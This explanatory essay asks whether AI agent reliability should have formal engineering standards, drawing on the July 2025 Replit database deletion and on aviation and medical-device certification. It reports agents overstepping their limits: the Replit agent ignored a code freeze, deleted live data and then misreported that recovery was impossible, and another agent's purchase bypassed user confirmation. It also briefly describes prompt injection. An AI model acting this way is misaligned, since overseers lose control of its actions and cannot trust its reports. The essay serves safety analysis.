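# Should the reliability of AI agents be an engineering discipline with its own standards?

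## What agent reliability means and what is in dispute

An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to pursue a goal over many steps, calling tools that act on other systems. Companies now let agents run code, change databases and issue refunds, often with nobody checking each action. An agent's reliability is how dependably it performs its intended function, without unacceptable side effects, under stated conditions and over a stated period. Engineers in aviation and medical devices have long used similar definitions as the basis for testing, incident reporting and certification. People disagree about whether agents need the same practices. A small but unusually well-documented accident in July 2025 raises most of the issues the two sides argue over.

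### The Replit deletion

Replit runs an online platform where people build software by describing what they want to a coding agent, a practice known as "vibe coding". Jason Lemkin, an investor and the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, began building an app there on 10 July 2025, according to Evoke Security (2025). He posted about the project as he went. In a post on 18 July, reproduced in Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database*, he dated the deletion of the database to the previous day.

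By SaaStr's own account, the agent deleted the production database, the live one the app ran on. It held 1,206 records of executives and roughly as many company profiles. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, an order to change nothing, and had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. The agent had already been changing code despite the freeze. When he asked about recovery, it replied that it had destroyed every version of the database and that no rollback was possible.

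That answer was wrong. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin recovered the data himself, while a Fast Company article, quoted in the blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, credits Replit with the recovery. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that covered database changes. SaaStr's account attributes the false answer to the agent's lack of access to Replit's documentation on backups.

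Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, confirmed the deletion on 20 July in a post that NDTV reproduced. He called it unacceptable, promised a refund and a postmortem, and said the company had begun to separate development and production databases automatically. Until then SaaStr's app had used one database for both, which Lemkin's team had not realised. A Replit spokesperson, quoted in The Cyber Express' *Replit AI Agent Deletes Codebase and Lies About It* (2025), said that developers had always been able to separate them but had to do so by hand. Replit also improved its restore function, gave the agent access to the documentation it had lacked, and announced a mode in which users could plan with the agent without risking live code. Two months later, according to its changelog entry *September 19, 2025* (2025), Replit let users choose among four levels of autonomy, from only working through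 a task list to fully autonomous planning.

### The parts of an agent

The data disappeared only because several factors combined. Press coverage mostly described the event as something "the AI" did, which is not detailed enough for an engineer.

The model is the trained network that takes in text and produces text, so it cannot act on a database directly. The scaffold, the ordinary software around the model, passes it the conversation and the project files, checks its output for requests to use a tool, and carries those requests out. Tools are the operations the model can request, such as editing a file or running a database command. Permissions determine what those operations can reach, and in this case the operations reached live data. Human approval is a point where the scaffold stops until a person agrees.

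Lemkin had only given the agent an instruction, which the model processes as more text, though he believed he had imposed human approval. According to SaaStr, enforcing a true freeze "was simply impossible within Replit's architecture". To hold, the freeze would have needed an action gate, a check outside the agent that allows or blocks an action before it takes effect. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that an operator should specify an agent's work as carefully as a junior employee's, restrict its authority as if it were an untrusted account on the network, and turn the instructions into permissions and gates that the agent cannot waive.

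Reliability is therefore a property of the whole system and cannot be judged from the model alone. Pan and colleagues give the example of a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. The model presents the procedure as current, a technician accepts it, and the repair goes wrong although no single component appears to have failed. Replit's remedies are consistent with this view, since the main ones changed permissions, the scaffold and the information available to the model, and did not require training a better model.

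### What a reliability claim needs

Reliability engineers often write reliability as a function of time, R(t) = P(T > t), where T is the time until the first failure. For an agent, t may be measured in tasks or tool calls instead of hours. Reliability depends heavily on the length of the period. An agent that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing each task, independently of the others, has only about a 37% chance of completing 1,000 tasks without a failure (0.999^1,000).

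But nobody can estimate T without first specifying what counts as a failure, under which conditions, and on what data. Pan and colleagues therefore consider a reliability claim valid only if it includes a failure definition, an operating envelope and documented evidence. The Replit case shows why each is important.

Whether Replit's agent failed, and how many times, depends on the definition of failure. If only permanent data loss counts, it did not fail, because the records were recovered. If any unauthorised destructive action counts, it failed once. If every change made during the freeze counts, it failed several times before the deletion, and its false answer about rollback is a further failure if the definition covers false statements. Pan and colleagues say the definition must be broad enough to cover unacceptable processes, including unauthorised actions and breaches of policy, as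 well as wrong outcomes. They also count it as a success when an agent recognises that its reasoning is incomplete and stops or hands over to a person. By that definition, Replit's agent would have performed reliably if it had stopped at the empty query result and asked Lemkin what to do, even with its task unfinished. The broad definition seems right for agents, because a breach that does no damage on one occasion can destroy data on another. But it requires someone to decide what was authorised, and most instructions are less clear than Lemkin's.

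A definition also needs a scale of severity, to measure how bad failures are separately from how often they occur. A deletion that a user can undo in an afternoon is less severe than one that also destroys the backups. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a founder who posts as lifeof_jer reported that a different coding agent had wiped a production database and its volume-level backups with a single command to the hosting provider.

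The operating envelope is the set of users, inputs, tools, permissions and conditions that the claim covers. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* reported that Replit's website billed the platform as "the safest place for vibe coding". That slogan has no envelope, because it doesn't specify which users or connected systems it covers. A developer who had set up two databases by hand was working under different conditions from Lemkin, who did not know that he had only one.

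The same question applies to the repaired product. Replit's spokesperson told The Cyber Express that the agent now "cannot modify production data under any circumstance". Replit's current documentation supports a narrower claim. The agent can edit the development database and can read the production one only through a read-only copy. When the user publishes the app, however, the agent's changes to the structure of the development database carry over to production, including any deleted columns or tables. The last safeguard is the user, who must approve changes that Replit flags because they could remove data. These protections don't cover databases from other providers, and the spokesperson advised developers to set their own access controls on those. Blocking direct writes to live data is still far stronger than asking a model to refrain, and a competent user can watch the remaining routes,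 but an accurate claim would mention them.

For Pan and colleagues, evidence combines testing before release with monitoring and incident analysis afterwards, and it holds only while the system and its conditions stay materially the same. A new model, prompt, tool or permission requires new tests of whatever it affects. Replit's changes of July 2025 probably made the product safer, but they therefore also made its earlier track record a poor guide to the new version.

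The public evidence on the Replit deletion is thin by this measure. The incident came after more than 100 hours of use by one customer. Calculating a failure rate would also require the exposure, meaning the total amount of comparable use by everyone, which the published accounts don't give. Pan and colleagues recommend using such accounts to classify causes, but not to compute rates.

Even the cause is less certain than the coverage suggested. Masad confirmed that the agent deleted the data. The widely repeated explanation that it "panicked" and ran a particular database command comes from text the agent generated when Lemkin questioned it, as quoted in 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer*. The same system had just been wrong about rollback. Its explanation is also odd, because it says the agent ran the command after the database appeared empty, yet that command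 is supposedly what emptied it. The agent's account does not settle the matter, though a log of the commands would. Secondary records are no more reliable. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in its incident monitor with an AI-generated summary, refers to "permanent data loss". NDTV reported the loss of an entire code base. LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* adds 4,000 invented users, who do not appear in SaaStr's account.

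### Capability, security and alignment

Capability is what an agent can do, usually reported as its average success rate on a set of tasks. Lemkin's agent was both capable and unreliable within a few hours. In his post about the deletion, he wrote that he and the agent had also rewritten the app's core pages that day and made them much better.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a Princeton University paper that cites the Replit case, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) explain why an average success rate hides how an agent fails. Suppose two agents each complete 80% of their tasks. One always fails on the same kinds of task, so its owner can give those to a person, while the other fails at random, so its owner must check everything. An average also gives a badly formatted reply the same weight as a deleted file. Rabanser and colleagues propose twelve metrics to measure what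 the average leaves out, and argue that a less capable system can be highly reliable within its operating limits while a more capable one is not. Capability and reliability are not fully independent, since an agent that never failed could not fail unpredictably or severely. But for agents that do fail, the two can differ, and buyers who see only a success rate cannot tell by how much.

Security deals with deliberate attempts to make a system fail. No attacker took part in the Replit deletion, but the damage might have looked identical if someone had hidden a command to erase the database in a web page the agent was reading, an attack called prompt injection. Researchers differ on whether reliability should cover attacks. Rabanser and colleagues restrict it to natural variation and accidental faults, whereas Pan and colleagues want the operating envelope to state which hostile conditions the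 system should withstand. The narrower definition is practical because one can estimate the frequency of accidental failures from ordinary use. An attacker looks for the one input that works and then repeats it, so a low failure rate among honest customers is weak evidence of security. Some safeguards still serve both purposes, since a permission setting that stops an agent from deleting live data by mistake also stops it from doing so at an attacker's request.

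Alignment concerns whether a system pursues the goals that people want it to pursue. An agent can be reliable and still pursue the wrong goal. For example, an owner might set up a customer-service agent to keep refunds low, and the agent might turn down valid claims in the same courteous way every time, without ever crashing or exceeding its permissions. That agent is very reliable by its owner's specification, and the customers' complaint is about the specification. Other systems have unobjectionable goals but carry them out erratically.

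Much of the commentary on Replit shifted from reliability to alignment. Words such as "lied", "rogue" and "cover-up" imply a motive that the public record does not establish. Missing documentation explains the statement about rollback at least as well. A reliability engineer can leave the motive open, because the action exceeded the agent's authority whatever the motive was. Reliability and alignment are harder to separate when an agent gets past its restrictions while doing its task well, as Pan and colleagues note has happened in cyber evaluations in 2026.

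### Disciplines, standards and certificates

A field counts as an engineering discipline when its members share definitions, take repeatable measurements, use design methods that colleagues can check, keep records of failure, and answer for their work. Work on agent reliability meets these criteria only in part. Pan and colleagues report that the field has no agreed definition of failure and rarely records exposure. They think its design methods are stronger, since it can adapt established techniques for listing the ways a system can fail (FMEA) and for turning recorded failures into fixes (FRACAS). Accountability is perhaps the weakest area. In the Replit case, nobody had to sign a statement that the database setup was fit for live data. The platform left it to the developer to separate the databases, and the customer, who was not a developer, assumed the platform had done it.

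People who call for "standards" often mean one of several different things. Suppose experts agree that no agent may alter a production database until a person has approved the change through a mechanism the agent cannot operate. If a recognised body publishes this rule as an agreed specification, it is a standard, and companies may ignore it unless a law or contract requires them to follow it. If a legislature makes the rule binding and attaches penalties, it is a law. In an audit, someone inspects a company's permissions and logs to see whether its practice matches the rule. A certificate is a third party's written statement that a product or organisation meets the standard.

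Any of these can exist without the others. A law may set duties without referring to a standard, and an auditor may work from a company's own policy. A certificate is only as good as the standard and the examination behind it. A certificate for an agent has a further weakness, because the next model update may change the certified system.

### Three positions

Supporters of standards specific to agents point out that, unlike older software, an agent can take different actions in response to the same request on different runs, and its behaviour can shift when a supplier updates the model. Kriti Goyal, a machine-learning engineer quoted by The Cyber Express, said that traditional testing frameworks are not designed to catch an agent that disregards instructions and then misreports what it did. Pan and colleagues call for standard taxonomies of failure with severity classes, and for reporting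 standards that pair each incident with a measure of exposure. In *New Paper*, an essay accompanying the Princeton study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan suggest that deployers consider requiring agents to meet reliability thresholds before they move from testing to live use, much as aviation requires certification before service.

Others think the Replit accident happened because basic precautions were neglected. Separate databases, minimal permissions and tested backups are long-established practices, and they would have protected Lemkin's data from a careless human as well as from an agent. Evoke Security wrote that experienced developers easily foresaw the accident. On this view, banks and hospitals are already responsible for what their software does, under rules that make no exception for agents, and separate standards would duplicate or confuse those rules. The argument is strongest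 where the agent doesn't need the dangerous permission, and weaker where its job requires one. An agent that issues refunds, for example, must be able to move money, and separating databases won't determine whether it pays the right customer.

Those who favour waiting accept that agents may eventually need formal standards but doubt that anyone can write good ones yet. Replit rebuilt its database arrangement and added new controls over the agent within about two months, so a detailed standard drafted that June would have been out of date by autumn. How to measure reliability is also unsettled. Rabanser and colleagues, who want action now, call their own findings tentative and concede that their choice of metrics is partly subjective. They also consider whether the problem will shrink by itself. A straight-line projection of current progress would bring agents to full reliability in about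 three years, but they reject it because they expect the step from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as the one from 90% to 99%. Someone who finds the straight line more plausible has a reason to hold off on formal standards, and can still favour voluntary testing and sharing incident reports in the meantime.

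## The argument from aviation and medical devices

Supporters of standards for agents often point to what older fields achieved. Aviation regulators approve an aircraft before it carries passengers, and medical-device regulators review many products before doctors can use them. Both demand more evidence as the possible harm grows. Advocates like to quote aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, but that limit does not apply to software in the way many people assume.

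### How aviation assures a system

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies each type of aircraft in the United States. Manufacturers may use the FAA's guide *AC 25.1309-1B* to show that an aircraft's systems are safe. The guide sorts failures by their effects and limits how often each class may occur.

| Severity class | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
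|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No requirement |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possible injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

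The International Federation of Airworthiness derives the billion from an overall objective of less than one accident per 10 million hours, or 10^-7 per hour. It assumes that a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, which leaves 10^-7 / 100 = 10^-9 per hour for each condition. The target therefore applies to each failure condition, not to the aircraft as a whole. If all the aircraft of one type fly 50 million hours in total, any one such condition is expected to occur at most 0.05 times.

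The FAA treats these figures as an aid to engineering judgement, and a design that meets them may still need other evidence. Designers must also assume that any single part will fail during any flight, however unlikely, and make sure the result is not catastrophic. They add backup systems, isolate components so that one failure doesn't cause another, and limit the damage a failure can do. The single database behind SaaStr's app lacked that isolation.

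Software needs a different approach from hardware because it doesn't wear out. It fails when a particular input exposes a mistake in the requirements, design or code. Engineers have no dependable way to count the mistakes they haven't found, so aviation controls how people write and check software. The main standard is DO-178C, which has five levels of rigour. According to Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance*, the level depends on what a software failure could do to the whole system. Developers must meet 71 objectives at the top level, such as tracing every requirement to the code that implements it, and 26 at the lowest level that has any. The FAA's *AC 20-115D* (2017) asks applicants to satisfy every objective for their level and to produce records showing that they have.

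A developer who does all this has given good reason to think that serious errors have been found and fixed, but has not shown that the software fails less than once in a billion hours. Some proposals for AI overlook this difference. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) cite the 10^-9 figure as proof that regulators can set verifiable thresholds for very complex systems. They propose that an authority set an acceptable failure probability for each AI system, and that testers check it by sampling the system's responses to randomly altered inputs. That may be a good idea, but aviation does not require such a probability for ordinary software, and it is doubtful that testing could establish a very small one for agents.

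### How regulators assure medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Most Class I devices, such as tongue depressors, can be sold without prior review. Most Class II devices, such as infusion pumps, go through 510(k) review, in which the manufacturer shows that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. Class III covers devices that sustain life or carry high risk, such as pacemakers, and the manufacturer normally needs clinical evidence that the device is safe and effective.

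Medical device manufacturers generally follow IEC 62304, a software life-cycle standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission. They put software in class A if its failure could not injure anyone, class B if it could cause a minor injury and class C if it could cause death or serious injury. Higher classes require more documentation of design and testing, but every class requires a procedure for maintaining the software and resolving problems after release. When manufacturers assign a class, they must assume that the software will fail. They can justify a lower class by adding a safeguard outside the software, such as a physical limit on the dose a machine can deliver. An action gate around an agent similarly limits harm without requiring anyone to estimate how often the model goes wrong.

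Medical device manufacturers still have obligations after the sale. They generally have 30 days to tell the FDA of a death or serious injury that their device may have caused or contributed to. They must also report malfunctions that would be likely to cause such harm if they happened again.

### The argument, premise by premise

Set out in steps, the argument for treating agents similarly runs as follows:

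1. Agents take consequential actions that nobody checks first.
2. The harm can fall on people who cannot judge whether the agent is reliable.
3. Market pressure alone will not correct this.
4. Regimes of defined failures, prior review and incident reporting reduced harm in other fields.
5. So agents need such a regime too.

Some agents do take unchecked actions. Besides the Replit deletion, Rabanser and colleagues mention an unauthorised purchase by OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, which bypassed the user confirmation step. A sceptic can reply that these harms are small. Aircraft rules exist because crashes kill people, and on the FAA's scale an unwanted purchase would have no safety effect and so face no probability limit. But a graded regime is meant to leave most agents alone and place its demands on the few that can do serious damage. It would need a new severity scale, though,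 because aviation's counts deaths, injuries and lost safety margins, while an agent's worst failures may be lost records, stolen money or leaked files.

Aircraft passengers and patients on infusion pumps cannot inspect the software they depend on. Many buyers of agents employ engineers who can test a product and restrict its permissions, but the person harmed is often not the buyer. Rabanser and colleagues describe a man who asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares for a trip to a family funeral. The chatbot wrongly told him that he could claim the discount after buying his ticket, and the airline refused to pay. That chatbot only supplied information, but an agent that handles refunds puts customers in the same position, because they did not choose the system and cannot test it.

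The Air Canada case also gives some support to those who trust existing incentives. The airline argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own statements. A Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay damages. Replit also changed its product quickly after bad publicity. Rabanser and colleagues found that newer models break fewer rules and give better calibrated estimates of their own success, which suggests to them that developers are deliberately working on both.

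Their results also show that agents have improved little at giving the same result on repeated runs, and that on one of the two benchmarks they have not become noticeably better at telling which of their answers are wrong. Buyers can't easily reward improvements they can't see. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a destructive error on each task. A company that tries it on 100 tasks has a 99% chance of seeing no such error (0.9999^100), so the trial would hardly distinguish it from a much safer product. Lawsuits help only when victims can trace the harm and afford to sue. Market pressure therefore seems likely to fix the errors that customers notice every day, but much less likely to fix rare, severe ones or those that hurt third parties. Companies may also want rules themselves. In the 1920s, leaders of the American aviation industry lobbied for federal regulation because they thought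 the public would not trust flying without it.

### Did regulation make flying safer?

Flying has become much safer. Ouyang reports in *Stratospheric safety standards* that the United States had 51 fatal aviation accidents in 1929, equivalent to about 7,000 a year today. Industry figures for 2022 imply that a person could fly every day for an average of about 25,000 years before a fatal accident. In *Airline safety*, Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra (2024) estimate that the worldwide risk of death fell from one per 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–77 to one per 13.7 million in 2018–22, a roughly 39-fold improvement.

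It is harder to say how much of this improvement came from regulation. Congress passed the Air Commerce Act, the first federal law on air safety, in 1926, and the worst year came three years later. The law clearly didn't bring a sudden improvement, but that doesn't mean it failed, since air traffic was growing fast and new institutions take time to work. The FAA began attaching probabilities to system failures only in 1982, after flying had been getting safer for decades. Meanwhile, jet engines replaced less reliable piston engines, and radar, weather forecasting and flight simulators all improved.

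Technology and regulation also worked together. Engineers invented a system that warns pilots when they are about to fly into the ground, and in the mid-1970s the FAA made airlines install it. Without that rule, some aircraft owners might not have paid for it. Differences between countries suggest that institutions also affect safety independently of technology. Barnett and Reig Torra found far higher risks in some groups of countries than in others, although airlines around the world fly many of the same aircraft types. This comparison is imperfect because richer countries also have better airports and can spend more on training.

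The aviation record is therefore good evidence that the whole system worked, including certification, pilot training, maintenance, air traffic control and accident investigation. It is weaker evidence for certification alone, which is what people usually have in mind when they propose copying aviation.

There is even less evidence for medical devices. The FDA warns that nobody can calculate rates of harm from its injury reports alone, because the reports don't show how often people used each device and many incidents go unreported. Review before sale has presumably kept some dangerous devices off the market, but there is no record of device accidents over time comparable to aviation's. Ouyang describes work by researchers who want people in health AI to learn from aviation, partly because clinicians often fear punishment for reporting errors.

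### When certification failed

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both had a new automatic function, MCAS, that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated the aircraft was pitched too high. MCAS used only one sensor at a time, and in both crashes that sensor gave a false reading. A rule against catastrophic single failures should have prevented this design, but Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted activation and correct it within seconds, and had rated the failure as less than catastrophic. The US National Transportation Safety Board later found that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions without the many simultaneous alarms a faulty sensor would set off.

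*Governing AI with Existing Authorities* (Corrigan, Daniels and colleagues, 2024) adds that Boeing gave pilots too little notice of the new system and too little training in overriding it. The paper also notes that the FAA had delegated parts of certification to outside parties, and that watchdogs had warned for years that the agency supervised them poorly.

Levy and Perl state that investigators have never attributed a commercial crash to a failure of software developed and certified under DO-178. The claim is compatible with the 737 MAX crashes because the MCAS software did what its requirements specified, and the requirements were wrong. DO-178C can show that code matches its specification, but the earlier safety assessment has to get the specification right. Developers of AI agents face the same problem with less to guide them, since much of an agent's specification is whatever a user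 types.

Device regulation has failed in a similar way. The FDA cleared DePuy's ASR XL, a metal-on-metal artificial hip, through the 510(k) procedure without a clinical study because it judged the hip equivalent to earlier products. DePuy recalled the hip in 2010 after many patients needed repeat surgery. Researchers later traced the chain of comparisons behind the clearance back more than five decades. In 2011 a committee of the US Institute of Medicine concluded that 510(k) was not designed to determine whether a device is safe and effective, and recommended replacing the procedure.

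In both cases the regulator approved a new product as a variation on an old one. The 737 MAX, for example, was legally an amendment to a design first certified in the 1960s. A regulator of AI agents would be tempted to do the same many times a year, whenever a supplier replaced the underlying model but the product looked the same to users.

### How far agents resemble aircraft

Even if the regimes worked, their methods may not suit agents. An aircraft system has a fixed function, and its manufacturer can list the conditions in which it will operate. A general-purpose agent may encounter any website, document or request. Rabanser and colleagues accept much of this objection. They write that a classical reliability claim needs an agreed meaning of failure, a known pattern of use and specified conditions, and that agents do not yet have these. They treat their metrics as a working substitute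 while the field develops the formal tools, and point out that software reliability engineering also began by counting defects before it had a theory.

The aviation comparison works better for narrow agents than for general assistants, because a company can list what a narrow agent may do. A refund agent, for example, may look up an order, check it against policy and pay up to a fixed amount. Nobody can write such a list for a general assistant. That is also a reason for companies to build narrow agents where the stakes are high.

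Engineers understand an aircraft's parts far better than anyone understands a large neural network, but aviation has also had to deal with systems too complex to analyse piece by piece. In 1998 an FAA advisory group raised the concern that methods designed for simpler systems might miss faults in highly integrated electronics. The industry responded by relying more on disciplined development and on checks of how the parts interact. This still required people to write the requirements and trace them through to the code. A neural network's behaviour comes from training, and nobody can point to the part of the model that carries out an instruction such as not to delete live data.

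Aircraft designs also change slowly, while AI suppliers can release several models in a year. Agents face deliberate attacks as well. The FAA's safety analysis covers events outside the aircraft, such as lightning and bird strikes, but explicitly excludes sabotage. Some AI researchers think a capable agent is more like an employee who might abuse their access than a machine part. If they are right, failure rates measured under normal conditions could be misleading, because an agent that misbehaved on purpose might do so only when it had the opportunity. Aviation handles deliberate attacks through separate security standards, and agents would need something similar.

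These differences weigh most against copying the numerical targets and the practice of certifying a design once and then leaving it largely unchanged. They weigh less against grading failures by severity, assuming that any single part will fail, and reporting harm after release, because people can do all three without understanding how the model works internally.

### How aviation and device regulators treat machine learning

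Regulators in both fields have started to adapt their rules to AI. Corrigan and colleagues found that the FAA probably needs no new legal powers to govern AI on board aircraft, but that its software rules will need revision. Those rules call for repeatable results, full traceability and comprehensive testing of typical inputs, and the FAA's certification practices don't cover the quality of training data. The FAA's own *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) distinguishes systems that have finished learning before they enter service from those that go on learning in use. It favours introducing AI step by step, starting where the risk is low.

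The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone further in writing detailed guidance. It divides AI into four levels, as EASA (2026) told a conference of aviation authorities in September:

- Level 0 systems process information without any link to decisions.
- Level 1 systems assist a person.
- Level 2 systems act under human oversight.
- Level 3 systems operate with little or no human intervention at the time.

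A learned model's behaviour depends on its data, so EASA wants evidence of how developers chose, labelled and checked that data. It also wants robustness tests and monitoring in service. According to the EASA roadmap, the agency's early guidance already applies to some certification projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements a regulator writes when existing rules don't cover a new feature.

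General rules are still at the proposal stage. In November 2025 EASA published draft specifications for trustworthy AI. *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply them to particular parts of aviation. In June 2026 EASA released draft guidance on Level 3 for comment (EASA, 2026). The agenda of its September 2026 AI conference included large language models, which underlie most of today's agents, as an emerging technology. So even the regulator with the most detailed plans had no finished method that a maker of agents could adopt.

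The FDA has more practical experience, having authorised more than a thousand AI-enabled devices, most of them for reading medical images. It has developed the most useful answer so far to frequent updates. In a predetermined change control plan, a manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. If the FDA approves the plan with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes later without a new application. For example, a company whose software detects strokes might get advance permission to retrain it on images from new scanners, as long as its accuracy on an agreed test stays above a set level. Congress gave the FDA explicit authority for such plans in 2022, and the agency issued final guidance on them for AI-enabled software in December 2024.

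An agent's supplier could make a similar commitment and release a new model only after it passes agreed tests. But the FDA's method depends on a stable intended use. The stroke detector is still used to detect strokes after retraining, so the manufacturer knows what to test. A new model can change a general-purpose agent's behaviour on thousands of tasks at once, including ones that users will think of only after the release. Change control plans therefore look promising for agents with a narrow job and much less so for general assistants.

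These precedents can also support using existing regulators. Corrigan and colleagues argue that a new AI agency would take years to staff, and that teaching aviation experts about AI is easier than teaching AI experts about every industry. Their argument is persuasive for an agent in a cockpit or a hospital, but no safety regulator oversees an agent that edits a small company's customer database. They acknowledge that some general-purpose systems may not fit neatly under any agency.

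### Should requirements rise with autonomy?

Rabanser and colleagues argue only that an agent should have to be more reliable the more it acts on its own, which is a more limited claim than the full argument from aviation. They contrast coding assistants, whose suggestions a programmer reviews before use, with customer-service agents, whose output is the final action. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as a coding assistant but unacceptable in customer service.

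Suppose the coding assistant and the customer-service agent each handle 1,000 tasks and fail on 100. If the programmer catches 95% of the coding assistant's mistakes, 5 get through, while all 100 of the customer-service agent's mistakes reach customers.

Existing regulators already apply a version of this idea. EASA says an AI tool may not need formal approval if someone fully and independently verifies its output, and that requirements should grow with the risk when people rely on the tool without such checks. US law similarly exempts some software that advises doctors if, among other conditions, the doctor can independently review the basis for each recommendation. The principle also avoids many of the problems with the aviation comparison because it doesn't require a one-in-a-billion target or a design that stays the same for years.

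The weak point is the human reviewer. Corrigan and colleagues warn of automation bias, the tendency to accept whatever an automated system recommends, and EASA states that placing a person "in the loop" is not enough. Reviewers may also pay less attention as an agent improves. Suppose the coding assistant now fails on only 10 tasks in 1,000, but the programmer has come to trust it and catches only half of the mistakes. Five still get through, the same number as before. The 737 MAX also had a human safeguard, but in its safety assessment Boeing assumed that pilots would react faster than they could in a real emergency. A company that wants lighter requirements because a person reviews the output should therefore have to show how many errors its reviewers catch.

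The type of product also doesn't determine how autonomous an agent is. Replit's coding agent would belong to the reviewed group, yet it could run commands on live data before anyone reviewed them. It makes more sense to assess each permission separately. The same agent might need no special approval to suggest code, but need strong evidence of reliability, or an action gate, before it may alter a production database.

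Requirements must also account for the severity of a possible failure, which aviation and device regulators grade first. A customer-service agent that can refund at most $20 works without supervision but can do little damage in any one case. A coding assistant that helps write the software for an infusion pump has a reviewer for every line, but a single missed error could still kill someone. Requirements based on autonomy alone would be stricter for the refund agent than for the coding assistant.

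## Measuring reliability separately from capability

Requirements that rise with autonomy or severity are useful only if someone can measure whether an agent meets them. The most detailed attempt to measure this so far is a framework that Rabanser and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2026. It divides reliability into four properties, based on ideas that recur in aviation, nuclear power, car manufacturing and other safety-critical fields. Consistency means an agent does the same thing when it repeats a task. Robustness means it keeps working despite faults and small changes. Predictability means its stated confidence is a good guide to whether it has succeeded. Safety, which they define narrowly, means it rarely breaks rules and does little harm when it does.

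### The twelve metrics

Each metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| Consistency | Action mix | Whether the runs use the same kinds of action equally often |
| Consistency | Action order | Whether the runs take their actions in the same sequence |
| Consistency | Resources | How steady cost, time and number of calls are between runs |
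| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools time out or return errors, relative to normal accuracy |
| Robustness | Environment | Accuracy when data formats and tool interfaces change, relative to normal accuracy |
| Robustness | Prompts | Accuracy when users word the request differently, relative to normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether tasks with a stated confidence of 80% succeed about 80% of the time |
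| Predictability | Discrimination | How often a success gets a higher stated confidence than a failure |
| Predictability | Brier score | Calibration and discrimination together |
| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| Safety | Harm severity | How mild the violations are when they occur |

To calculate outcome consistency, testers run each task several times and find p, the share of runs that succeed. The task's score is (2p − 1)^2, and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. A task that the agent solves in four runs out of five scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)^2 = 0.36.

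Each robustness metric is an agent's accuracy under a given change divided by its normal accuracy, capped at 1. An agent that normally solves 80% of its tasks, but only 60% when users word them differently, scores 0.75. A much weaker agent that solves 20% either way scores 1.

The Brier score is 1 minus the average of (c − y)^2, where c is the agent's stated confidence between 0 and 1, and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. A confidence of 0.9 gives a squared error of 0.01 if the task succeeds and 0.81 if it fails, so the score penalises confident mistakes heavily. It also penalises confidence that doesn't distinguish successes from failures. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of a code-reviewing agent that reports about 70% confidence in every review. Even if 70% of the reviews are correct, which makes the agent well calibrated, a programmer can't tell which ones to check.

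The safety score is 1 − P(violation) × E(severity given a violation), where P is a probability and E is an average. Each violation has a severity of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, and if a task has several violations, only the most severe one counts. If an agent breaks a rule in 10% of tasks with an average severity of 0.5, its safety score is 1 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95.

### Two agents with the same success rate

Suppose two agents each succeed on 60% of attempts at a set of ten tasks. Agent A always solves the same six tasks and fails the other four. Agent B has a 60% chance of solving any task on each attempt.

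Two further measures help to compare reliability with capability. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026), a study of agents that use ordinary computer programs, uses pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at a task, averaged over tasks. The older measure, pass@k, is the probability that it succeeds at least once in k attempts.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
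|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 60% | 60% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | (2 × 0.6 − 1)^2 = 0.04 |
| pass@5 | 0.60 | 1 − 0.4^5 = 0.99 |
| pass^5 | 0.60 | 0.6^5 = 0.08 |

Agent B scores far better on pass@5, which is the right measure for a programmer who can generate five attempts and keep one that passes the tests. An airline that handles the same request for five customers must get all five right, so pass^5 suits it, and Agent A scores far better on that measure.

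Agent A has a perfect consistency score of 1 even though it fails four tasks every time, and an agent that failed every run would also score 1. Outcome consistency should therefore be read alongside the success rate. The consistency figures in the table use the agents' true success probabilities. With only five runs per task, Agent B would sometimes succeed or fail in all five by chance, and its measured consistency would average about 0.23.

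Real agents fall between these extremes. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reports results for OpenAI's GPT-5 on software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent always solved about a third of these tasks, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Why safety stays out of the average

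Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, robustness and predictability into an overall reliability score, but report safety separately. They reason that serious violations are rare and an average would hide them.

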